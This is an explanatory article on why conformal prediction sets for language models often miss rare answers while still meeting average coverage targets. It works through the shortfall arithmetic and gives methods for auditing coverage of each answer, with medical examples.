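# Why Conformal Prediction Misses Rare Answers in Language Models, and How to Correct It

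## How a conformal prediction set is built and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for expressing how uncertain a model's answer is. It returns a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. It works with any model that produces a number for each candidate, and the model doesn't need retraining. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the theory around the turn of the century, and in 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version. Work applying it to large language models began in 2023, and by early 2026 Ashby, Nguyen and Luo had reviewed 106 papers in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*.

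Conformal prediction is attractive because its guarantee holds for any model and any sample size. But the guarantee applies on average over all cases, so a predictor can meet it while regularly leaving out rare answers, such as an uncommon diagnosis or an endangered plant. This happens because of how the procedure sets its threshold.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained model and a calibration set, meaning questions with known answers that played no part in training. It also needs a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits a question according to the model. Higher is worse. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the candidate. The user then fixes an error level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer; 0.10 means a 90% target. With n calibration questions, the steps that Angelopoulos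 and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out are these:

1. For each calibration question, compute the score of the right answer. The scores of the wrong answers play no role.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate and keep each one at or below the threshold.

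Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, and the probabilities it gives to the right options are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.64, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.12. Each option's score is one minus its probability, so the ten scores, from best to worst, are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.17, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.88. On a new question, the model gives option A a probability of 0.46, B 0.37, C 0.13 and D 0.04, so their scores are 0.54, 0.63, 0.87 and 0.96.

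| Error level α | Rank to take, ⌈11(1−α)⌉ | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9th | 0.65 | A, B |
| 0.10 | 10th | 0.88 | A, B, C |
| 0.05 | 11th | infinite | A, B, C, D |

In the last row, the calibration set is too small for the target. The threshold should be the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so it is set to infinity and the prediction set includes every candidate. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n+1). In the middle row, a single hard question, the one where the right option got only 0.12, sets the threshold for all later questions.

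### What the guarantee is, and why it holds

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1−α. If no two scores tie, that probability exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

Angelopoulos and Bates give a short proof in an appendix. The right answer to the new question also has a score, although we don't know which candidate is right. Together with the ten calibration scores, that makes eleven. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is k/11. That calibration score is the threshold, and the right answer is in the set exactly when its score is at or below it. For α = 0.10 we took k = 10, so the set contains the right answer with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

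This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives many right answers bad scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets too large to be useful, though they are still valid.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases does not change their joint probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains. Even this weaker assumption is hard to justify for language, and Ashby and colleagues call it a mathematical approximation.

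How far coverage falls below the target depends on how different the new questions are from the calibration questions. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using exam questions, the model LLaMA-13B and a 90% target. Coverage was close to 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject, but about 83% when they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics. It fell less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

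The guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over test questions. Any one calibration set yields a true coverage somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a beta distribution, whose spread shrinks as n grows. At a 90% target, 1,000 calibration questions typically put the true coverage between 88% and 92%. Staying within five points of the target nine times out of ten takes 102 questions, and staying within one point takes 2,491. With only ten questions, as in the example above, roughly one calibration set in nine leaves the true coverage below 80%, by the same formula.

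### Marginal, class-conditional and macro-coverage

So far "coverage" has meant marginal coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer, averaged over all cases as they come. For rare answers we need finer notions. Statisticians call each possible answer a class or a label, and class-conditional coverage is the same probability computed only over cases whose right answer is a given label. Write p(y) for the share of cases in which label y is right, cov(y) for its class-conditional coverage, and K for the number of labels. Then, as Ding, Fermanian and Salmon set out in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025):

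marginal coverage = Σ p(y) · cov(y)

macro-coverage = (1/K) · Σ cov(y)

Marginal coverage and macro-coverage both average the coverage of the K individual labels. Marginal coverage weights each label by how common it is, so a label that is right once in ten thousand cases barely affects the average. Macro-coverage, which Ding and colleagues introduced by analogy with an older accuracy measure, weights every label equally. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) treats both as members of a family of measures that sort the labels into groups and take a weighted average of the groups' coverage. If all the labels are in a single group, this average is marginal coverage.

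The standard procedure guarantees marginal coverage and neither of the others. The most demanding goal is class-conditional coverage of at least 1−α for every label at once, since it implies the same level for both averages. Macro-coverage is a compromise. It can be high while a few labels do badly, so long as the rest make up for them. (None of this is coverage conditional on the question itself, meaning 90% for each particular input. That property is impossible to guarantee in general.)

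Class-conditional coverage and macro-coverage only make sense for labels that recur and keep their meaning from one question to the next, as diagnosis codes do. The letters A to D on an exam change meaning with each question, so a coverage figure for "C" would only describe questions whose correct answer is listed third. Much of the published work on language models uses such exams, which limits what we can learn from it about rare answers.

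### Two common scores

The score in the worked example, one minus the probability of the answer, is called LAC, for least ambiguous set-valued classifier. If the model's probabilities are accurate, no other score reaches the same marginal coverage with smaller sets on average. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, however, LAC tends to cover easy subgroups too often and hard ones too rarely.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a cumulative score instead. APS ranks the candidates from most to least probable and scores each one by adding its probability to those of all the candidates ranked above it. In the example, A scores 0.46, B 0.83, C 0.96 and D 1.00. On an easy question, a top answer with probability 0.97 also scores 0.97, which may exceed the threshold and leave the set empty. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore also keep the candidate that brings the total up to or past the threshold.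 With a threshold of 0.90, the easy question would get a set of one candidate and our example a set of three. Another version multiplies the candidate's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1 before adding it.

APS aims for even coverage across easy and hard questions, not across common and rare labels, so it isn't designed to help rare answers. Ding and colleagues set it aside for that reason and because its sets are larger. A regularised variant, RAPS, adds a penalty for candidates far down the ranking. The penalty makes the sets smaller and more stable, but it can only lower the chance of including a right answer that the model ranks low.

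### Where a language model supplies the scores

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then uses the softmax function to turn these logits into probabilities.

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Kumar and colleagues took the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D after the question, applied softmax to those four alone, and averaged the resulting probabilities over ten versions of the prompt. Each option's score was one minus its average probability, so even an option with a very small probability gets a score.

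Token probabilities can still be used when the answer is free text. Some methods build a set of possible next tokens at each step of generation. Others score a whole answer by the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) does this when the tokens' log-probabilities are available and uses sampling otherwise.

The fallback matters because many commercial models return little besides text. The user draws several answers to the same question and uses the share of draws that gave a particular answer to estimate its probability. The number of draws is called the sampling budget. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, drew 20 answers per question from six models and compared how well uncertainty measures computed from frequencies and from logits told right answers from wrong ones. On the MMLU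 exam benchmark, frequencies averaged 0.673 and logits 0.661, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequencies therefore worked about as well as logits in this test, though neither worked very well.

Frequencies are coarse, however. Twenty draws allow only 21 different values, so many candidates tie, and a threshold cannot separate them. *API Is Enough* (2024) reports this problem and adds two finer signals to separate tied candidates: how spread out the sampled answers are, and how similar in meaning each one is to the top answer. Comparing results across the literature, Ashby and colleagues expected methods without logits to do worse but found that they had lower coverage error and smaller sets on average. The comparison spans different tasks and models, so it is weaker evidence than a test of both kinds of method on the same tasks and models.

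Responses to open-ended questions can differ in wording but give the same answer, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, therefore group sampled responses by meaning and call a group admissible if it matches the reference answer. The score of a calibration question is one minus the highest reliability among its admissible answers. Reliability can be plain frequency or, in their own method, an equal mix of frequency and a signal from the model's internal layers. If none of the sampled answers is admissible, the score is infinite. The prediction set succeeds if it contains at least one admissible answer.

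### Three kinds of rarity

An answer can be rare in the calibration data or rare in the model's output, and the two need not go together.

A rare label, correct in perhaps 3 of 1,000 calibration cases, barely moves the threshold because its three scores are sorted together with 997 others. If the model tends to give this label low probabilities even when it is correct, the prediction sets will usually miss it. The marginal guarantee still holds because so few cases are involved.

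A label can also be absent from the calibration data. This happens easily because, as Ding and colleagues point out, training uses up most of the available examples of a rare class. Such a label can still enter a prediction set, since the procedure compares every candidate with the same threshold, whether or not that candidate was ever correct during calibration. The marginal guarantee does not depend on having seen every label. However, the user cannot estimate a separate threshold for the missing label, because it has no calibration scores. The label must also be on the list of candidates. If a developer compiles the list from the labels seen so far, a new label cannot enter the set, and *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) works out how far the coverage of standard methods then falls short.

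A correct answer that the model seldom generates is a different problem. It depends on the model and the particular question, and it can't be measured by counting how often the answer appears in the calibration data. "Paris" may be the right answer to forty calibration questions and still not appear among ten samples for another, oddly worded question. Conversely, a model may readily name a disease that no calibration case contains. When the candidates are only the answers the model sampled, no threshold, even an infinite one, can add an unsampled answer to the prediction set.

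When the list of labels is fixed and complete, a high enough threshold includes every label, so the user can always reach the marginal coverage target by accepting larger sets, even if some labels are rare in the calibration data. When candidates are sampled, the set can include only answers that appear in the samples. If the samples contain no admissible answer for more than 10% of questions, no threshold can achieve 90% marginal coverage at that sampling budget.

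## Why rare answers are left out while the average target is met

Marginal coverage gives common answers most of the weight, so a predictor can meet its target by covering common answers slightly more often than the target rate and rare ones far less often. The size of the shortfall depends on the labels' frequencies, and the model's scores determine which answers are left out.

### The size of the shortfall

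Take a task with two possible answers, one common and one rare. Write p for the share of cases in which the common answer is right and r = 1 − p for the rare answer's share. If the predictor exactly meets its target, then

p · cov(common) + r · cov(rare) = 1 − α

Because p and r add up to one, the right-hand side equals p(1−α) + r(1−α). Rearranging gives

(1−α) − cov(rare) = (p/r) · [cov(common) − (1−α)]

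The left-hand side is the rare answer's shortfall below the target, and the bracket is the common answer's surplus above it. The shortfall equals the surplus multiplied by the ratio of common to rare cases.

Suppose the common answer is right in 95% of cases and the rare one in 5%, the target is 90% coverage, and the common answer's coverage is 94%, which is 4 points above the target. Common cases are 19 times as frequent as rare ones, so average coverage is still 90% when the rare answer's coverage is 76 points below the target, at 14%. Out of 10,000 cases, the sets miss the right answer in 570 of the 9,500 common cases and 430 of the 500 rare ones. The total is 1,000 misses, the 10% that the target allows.

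*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) calls this relation conservation of coverage. On one of the paper's drug-screening datasets, it matched the measured result to within about a point. The formula requires both the class frequencies and the surplus, which we learn only by running the predictor, so class frequencies alone can't predict the size of the gap, although the paper says they can.

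### How low coverage can fall

The common answer's coverage can't exceed 100%, so its surplus can't exceed α. Putting that limit into the formula gives the lowest coverage that the rare answer can have while the predictor still meets its target:

cov(rare) ≥ 1 − α/r

| Share of cases in which the answer is right | Lowest coverage at α = 0.10 | At α = 0.05 | At α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
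| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an answer accounts for at most a fraction α of cases, the predictor can miss it every time and still meet the guarantee. The same is true of any group of answers whose combined share is at most α. For example, if ten of 1,000 diagnoses account for 90% of patients, a predictor that always covers those ten and never covers the other 990 has 90% marginal coverage but 1% macro-coverage.

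As the table suggests, choosing a smaller α can help. This works for moderately rare answers if the user can accept larger sets, but it becomes impractical for very rare ones. Protecting an answer that is right once in 10,000 cases requires an α below 0.0001. With fewer than 10,000 calibration questions, the threshold is then infinite, so every set contains every candidate.

### Why the common answers get the surplus

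The formula allows either the common or the rare answer to have higher coverage. If the common answer's coverage were 89.5%, the rare answer's would be 99.5%. Rare answers usually have lower coverage because the model gives them low probabilities, while the threshold depends mostly on the common cases.

Suppose the common answer is right for 950 of 1,000 calibration questions and the rare one is right for the other 50. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. In the worst case, all 50 rare scores are higher than every common score, so the threshold is the 901st smallest common score, which covers 94.8% of the common cases and none of the rare ones. If the 50 rare cases were deleted from the calibration set, the threshold would be the 856th smallest common score. Including them therefore moves the threshold by only 45 places, even though the model did as badly as possible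 on them.

Language models rank right answers lower when those answers are rare in the world. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings from 2,000 patient records and asked for five ranked diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.2% of cases for diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000, but in 4.6% of cases for rarer diseases. The rates for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 48.2% and 18.6%, and letting it reason before answering raised its rate for the rarer diseases only to 22.4%.

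The rarer diseases may be harder to recognise, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A simple program that matches findings against disease profiles scored 31.4% and 25.6%, a much smaller drop. These scores may be too high because the profiles and the patient records share sources, and a stricter check cut the second figure to 5.2%. Jiang and colleagues measured ranks, not nonconformity scores, and they defined rarity by how many people have a disease. Nearly half of their sample had one of the rarer diseases. Their results therefore support only the part of the explanation that links rarity to a low rank, and don't show what coverage would be.

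Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, measured coverage separately for each answer, though on a very small language model, BERT-tiny, and on tasks with two answers. Their score compares how close a text lies, in the model's internal representation, to training examples with the candidate answer and to examples with the other answer. It doesn't use the model's output probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, overall coverage was close to the target, but coverage of "false", the less common answer, fell far below it. The model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false".

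On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, the sets never contained "unacceptable" when it was the correct answer at error levels above 0.25. This example is less clear because overall coverage was also slightly below the target. Both tasks are also milder than the situations that matter most here, because each has only two possible answers and neither is rare.

An answer can lose coverage without being rare. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the standard procedure to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose classes have broadly similar numbers of images. Marginal coverage was 89.8% against a 90% target, but coverage was 99.2% for "flamingo" and only 50.8% for "water jug", because water jugs are hard to recognise. When an answer is rare, its coverage can fall much further without disturbing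 the average. A rare answer can still have high coverage if the model recognises it easily.

In practice, conformal prediction often meets its average coverage target while leaving out rare answers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that, in a set of skin-lesion images, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for the common mole and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

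Correcting the model's general over- or underconfidence won't fix this. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov argue that it is the wrong tool because common cases still largely determine the threshold. When there are only two candidate answers, temperature scaling doesn't change the prediction sets at all, because it keeps the scores in the same order and the threshold is the score at a certain rank. The same paper also finds a shortfall with APS, so the problem isn't limited to the LAC score.

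### A perfect model does not remove the problem

Some of the low probabilities are mistakes that a better model would make less often. But even an accurate model must give rare answers low probabilities when the evidence is weak. For example, if one disease is 19 times as common as another, the two are equally probable only when the symptoms are 19 times as likely under the rare disease as under the common one.

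Suppose the symptoms don't distinguish the diseases. Every patient has a 95% chance of the common disease and a 5% chance of the rare one, and a perfect model gives these probabilities each time. The right answer has a score of 0.05 in about 95% of calibration cases and 0.95 in the rest. With a reasonably large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is 0.05, so every prediction set contains only the common disease. Coverage is 95% given any patient's symptoms but zero among patients who have the rare disease.

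Most questions give the model more information than this. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example with the same 95% and 5% shares, in which a measurement helps to separate the two classes. The measurement averages −1 in common cases and +1 in rare ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a 90% target, the smallest possible sets cover about 94% of common cases and 9% of rare ones. Model error can't explain this result, because the true probabilities are known.

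About 8% of those sets are empty because neither answer is probable enough to pass the threshold. If we fill each empty set with the more probable answer, overall coverage rises to 96%, but the rare answer's coverage reaches only about 32%. More training could not improve these probabilities. A user who wants to cover more of the rare cases has to accept larger sets or miss more of the common ones.

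### Guarantees for particular kinds of question

The weighted-average formula applies to groups of questions just as it does to answers. A predictor can meet its overall target while falling far short of it on neurology questions, for example, or on patients from a small minority. Researchers have put much work into correcting this, but their corrections don't necessarily protect rare answers.

The ideal would be 90% coverage for each individual question, which no method can guarantee in general. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, restate this ideal as a condition on averages. Let X be the question, Y its right answer and C(X) the prediction set. Coverage is exactly 1−α for every question if, for every function f of the question,

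E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] = 0

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals one when the set contains the right answer and zero otherwise, and E is the average over cases. Each f weights the questions. Requiring the equation only for a constant f gives marginal coverage, while requiring it for functions that pick out chosen groups of questions gives coverage for each group, even if the groups overlap.

The method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question. It uses quantile regression, which estimates from those features the level that a chosen share of scores will stay below. For each candidate answer, the method adds the new question to the calibration data as though that candidate were right, refits the regression, and keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold.

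Researchers have applied this approach to language models in two ways. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims from a response, so that what remains has a stated probability of containing no false claim. With one threshold for all prompts, the actual probability was substantially lower for subjects that were probably scarce in the training text. The paper's method can calibrate this probability by topic. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the approach to sets of sampled answers. In the paper's simulation, a single threshold covered easy prompts too often and hard ones too rarely, while thresholds that varied with difficulty kept coverage close to the target across the whole range.

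These are improvements, but every f in the condition depends only on the question. In the example of the two indistinguishable diseases, each patient's set has 95% coverage, so coverage is 95% however we weight the patients, even though the rare disease never appears. To get exactly 90% coverage, we can randomly drop the common disease from about one set in twenty. That satisfies the equation for every f, but the rare disease's coverage is still zero.

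*Set-valued classification* (2021), an overview of methods that return several labels, includes a result that explains why rare answers are left out. For a given question, coverage is the sum of the true probabilities of the candidates in the set. The smallest set that reaches 90% coverage consists of the most probable candidates, added in order until their sum is at least 90%. If an answer is always the least probable candidate and never has more than a 10% chance of being correct, the others reach 90% without it, so the set never includes it.

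*Knowing what you know* (2020), however, reports a simulation in which methods that aimed for coverage on each question covered minority classes better than the standard method did. The simulation had one majority class, with about 70% of the data, and three minority classes that overlapped with one another but were clearly separated from the majority. The standard method covered nearly all of the majority cases and too few of the others.

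This is because the groups were separated, so the input showed whether a case belonged to the majority or a minority. A method could therefore find the hard cases and give them larger sets. In the two-disease example, however, nothing about the patient shows which cases need a larger set.

Many questions put to language models have only one right answer, fully determined by the wording. For those, 90% coverage of every individual question would give 90% coverage of every answer, but no method can guarantee coverage for every individual question. Users can get coverage for groups of questions, such as all neurology questions. Some diagnoses in that group are more common than others, and the group's coverage is again an average weighted by how common each one is, so rare diagnoses can be missed while the group meets its target. To protect a rare answer, the guarantee has to refer to the answer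 itself. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method of Gibbs and colleagues to groups defined by the input and the label together.

### When leaving out rare answers is reasonable

A good reason to use the standard procedure is that, with accurate probabilities, the LAC score gives the smallest sets for a given marginal coverage, as Sadinle and colleagues proved. Each candidate adds one to the size of a set and its own probability to the coverage. Taking the most probable candidates first, across all questions, therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest candidates. Rare answers often add the least coverage for the same increase in size.

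In the example of the two indistinguishable diseases, adding the rare one to every set doubles the set size. For every 100 patients, the doctor has to consider 100 more candidates to find five more correct diagnoses, or 20 extra candidates for each additional correct diagnosis.

Equalising coverage doesn't reduce the total number of misses either. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, bringing both answers to 90% coverage raises misses among the common cases from 570 to 950 and lowers misses among the rare ones from 430 to 50, so the total is still 1,000. If every miss does the same harm, we have gained nothing, and we have probably made the sets larger.

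The dispute depends on whether all misses are equally harmful, and in the applications that motivate this research they are not. The 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues imagines a system that reads head scans and returns sets such as "normal, concussion" but never includes a brain haemorrhage. No doctor would accept it, whatever its average coverage. In their later work on plant identification, Ding and colleagues point out that most threatened species in their data are among those with the fewest images. They also warn that if people choose labels from the sets a model offers, and those labels then train the next model, answers missing from the sets may gradually disappear from the data. Sadinle and colleagues themselves say that controlling total error can be unsatisfactory when one class is much more common than the others, and go on to control each class separately.

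A simple calculation accommodates both positions. Let c be the harm from showing the user one more candidate, and m(y) the harm from missing answer y when it is right. Including y is worthwhile when its probability is greater than c/m(y). If all misses are equally harmful, the cutoff is the same for every answer, as in the standard procedure. If missing the rare disease is more than twenty times as harmful as showing one more candidate, a 5% chance is enough to include it. The rule doesn't depend on rarity itself, so a rare but harmless condition can stay out of the set, while a common and dangerous one may need a lower cutoff than the standard procedure uses.

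## How to check whether a language model's prediction sets miss rare answers

To check whether a predictor misses rare answers, an auditor has to measure coverage for those answers separately. This requires a test set of questions with known answers that the developer did not use for training or calibration. The auditor keeps the threshold fixed in order to measure how well the predictor in use covers each answer.

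### Choosing what counts as an answer

Coverage by option letter doesn't show whether prediction sets miss rare answers, because each letter stands for a different answer in each exam question. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two models on 2,816 English medical exam questions. One of the models, Jais, chose C for 49.0% of the questions, although C was correct for only 21.9%. Low coverage for A would therefore suggest a bias toward other letters.

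An auditor should label each question with the content of its right answer, such as a diagnosis or a drug, giving synonyms the same label. Exam benchmarks are often too small for this, since most right answers probably occur only once or twice in a few thousand questions. Tasks whose answers come from a fixed list of codes are more suitable.

Medical codes come in several levels of detail, and a rare code at a detailed level can be part of a common category at a coarser one. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) trained small LLaMA models to assign causes of death to Portuguese certificates, using the International Classification of Diseases. The table gives the results for the model they judged best. Accuracy is the share of certificates for which the model's first choice was right. Macro recall is the average of that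 share across codes, with each code weighted equally.

| Level | Number of codes | Accuracy | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 21 | 92.5% | 75.2% |
| Block | 1,131 | 85.7% | 35.5% |
| Full code | 3,644 | 80.6% | 21.0% |

These figures describe first choices rather than prediction sets, but coverage can follow the same pattern because a chapter combines rare codes with common ones. The auditor should measure coverage at the level where a mistake matters to the user.

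### Counting cases and calculating coverage

The next step is to count the calibration cases and test cases for every answer on the candidate list, including answers that have none. Dropping unseen answers makes the results look better than they are, but the effect on the average is small. Coutinho and colleagues also tested their model on 57,089 later certificates, after setting aside 71 whose codes were absent from the main data. When they put those back, the model got one of the 71 right, but overall accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 74.6%.

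For each answer y, the estimated coverage is

ĉ(y) = (test cases where y is right and the set contains y) / (test cases where y is right)

The unweighted average of the ĉ(y) values estimates macro-coverage. It excludes answers with no test cases, which have no ĉ(y), so the auditor should also report how many answers are excluded.

Ding and colleagues (2023) use the average class coverage gap, which is the average distance between each answer's coverage and the target. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) uses the share of answers that reach the target, the shortfall weighted by each answer's frequency, and the worst answer's error. The next table applies these four measures to the earlier example, in which a common answer had 94% coverage and an answer that was right in 5% of cases had 14%.

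| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 90% |
| Macro-coverage | 54% |
| Average class coverage gap | 40 points |
| Answers that reach the target | 1 of 2 |
| Shortfall weighted by frequency | 3.8 points |
| Largest shortfall | 76 points |

Weighting by frequency nearly hides the problem again. The average gap has a different weakness because it treats coverage above the target as the same kind of error as coverage below it. Macro-coverage and the largest shortfall are more useful here, as long as the auditor also publishes the figures for each answer.

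A check should report set size as well as coverage, because a predictor can cover rare answers by including nearly every option. On Mariya's Arabic questions, with a 90% coverage target, Jais's sets contained 89% of the options on average, and two-thirds of the sets contained every option. Choosing 90% of the options at random would have done about as well.

If the candidates are answers sampled from the model, the auditor also needs the hit rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is right. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical question answering, reports this figure. Coverage can't be higher than the hit rate. If the hit rate for a rare answer is low, the model usually isn't generating it. If the hit rate is high but coverage is low, the threshold is removing the answer, and the user needs a different correction.

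### How little a few test cases prove

Suppose the sets contain a rare diagnosis in 17 of the 20 test cases where it is right. Observed coverage is 85%, but another 20 patients might have given a quite different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[ĉ + z²/2n ± z·√(ĉ(1−ĉ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of test cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

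| Sets containing the right answer | Observed coverage | 95% interval | Can we rule out 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% | No |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% | No |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | Yes |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% | No |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% | Yes |

At a 90% target, an observed shortfall of five points counts as evidence of low coverage only with about 139 test cases or more, and a shortfall of ten points only with about 35 or more. Few rare answers have that many test cases. If the prediction sets include a rare answer in 17 of 20 cases, that doesn't show that its coverage meets the target, because the result is also compatible with a true coverage of 65%.

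Checking many answers at once creates the opposite problem, making a predictor appear to fail even when it covers every answer at the same rate. If 1,000 answers each have 20 test cases and a true coverage of exactly 90%, about 11 of them will have a measured coverage of 70% or lower by chance, and the lowest will usually be at 65% or below. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) warns about this bias in work on materials data. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true rate, and the effect is largest when the groups are smallest.

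Simulation can show how low the worst answer's coverage would fall by chance. The auditor assumes every answer has the predictor's overall coverage and randomly draws whether each test case is covered, keeping each answer's actual number of test cases. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range for the lowest coverage. An observed minimum well below that range is evidence that the predictor covers some answers less often than others.

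Two of the other summaries need the same treatment. In the imaginary case above, where every answer is exactly on target, only about 68% of the answers would appear to reach the target, and the average class coverage gap would be about five points. Macro-coverage doesn't have this bias because errors in both directions cancel out. With 1,000 answers and 20 test cases each, its standard error would be only about 0.2 points. An audit can therefore establish that rare answers have low coverage as a group with far less data than it needs to identify which ones.

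### Pooling answers and repeating random splits

When individual answers have too few test cases, the auditor can pool them into bands by how often they occur in the calibration data: never, once or twice, three to ten times, and so on. It is best to fix the bands before looking at coverage, because boundaries chosen afterward can easily produce or hide a gap. If a band contains 100 diagnoses with three test cases each, and the sets include the right diagnosis in 255 of the 300 cases, coverage is 85%, with an interval of about 81% to 89%. That is good evidence of a shortfall for the band.

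However, an average of 85% across the band's 100 diagnoses could mean that every diagnosis has 85% coverage, or that ten have none and the other 90 have about 94%. The auditor can check by counting the diagnoses that the sets missed in all three test cases. If every diagnosis had 85% coverage, we would expect fewer than one such diagnosis, so finding ten would show that the sets fail completely on some diagnoses despite the band's average.

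Pooling by meaning, such as combining all heart diseases, is riskier because the common diseases dominate the result. But it makes sense if the user only needs the right general category.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes an alternative to bands: training a second model to predict, from the question, whether the prediction set will contain the right answer. If every question had 90% coverage, no such model could beat a constant forecast of 90%, so one that does beat it on fresh data shows that coverage is uneven. But coverage can be correct for every question while a rare answer never appears, as in the example of the two indistinguishable diseases. To detect that, the auditor would also have to give the second model the right answer or its frequency.

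Researchers also often repeat the random split between calibration and test data and average the results. This makes the result depend less on where a few rare cases fall, but it doesn't create new cases. If 20 patients have a rare disease and each of 100 splits puts ten of them in the test set, the splits yield 1,000 results. Treating these as independent would give an interval of 83% to 87% around a coverage of 85%, but with only 20 patients, the interval should be about 64% to 95%. Mariya likewise notes that the study's own 100 splits overlap, so their spread doesn't measure uncertainty about the wider population.

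Averaging over 100 calibration splits also hides how much coverage varies from one split to another. For Qwen on the English questions, average coverage was 90.5%, but a single split could plausibly give anything from 86.0% to 93.5%. This variation matters because a deployed system uses the threshold from only one calibration.

### Telling rarity from difficulty

Low coverage for an answer doesn't prove that rarity is the cause, as the photographs of water jugs showed. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a language model. The researchers gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each patient was at high risk of dying in hospital. They queried it 30 times per patient and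 used the LAC score. They used half of the 1,354 records for calibration and half for testing.

Overall coverage was 90.4% against a 90% target, but it was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. With roughly 340 survivors in the test half, the interval for their coverage is about 77% to 85%, so chance can't explain the difference.

Survivors had low coverage because the model recognised them poorly, not because they were rare. They made up 80.7% of the original 4,714 admissions, and the researchers then dropped most of them to balance the two outcomes. The model correctly identified 93% of the deaths but only 13% of the survivors, and it often mistook long notes full of alarming terms for signs of a coming death. The prompt may have contributed, because a patient can be at high risk and still survive. "Yes" is then a reasonable reply, but the study counts it as wrong.

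The survivors' sets were also larger, averaging 1.80 answers against 1.54 for the deaths, so larger sets don't necessarily mean better coverage. No set was empty, so every miss was a set containing only the wrong outcome. Only 20.1% of survivors got a single-answer set, and 18.9% of survivors got one that contained only death. Nearly every survivor with an apparently confident prediction was therefore predicted to die. Across both groups, about 29% of single-answer sets were wrong.

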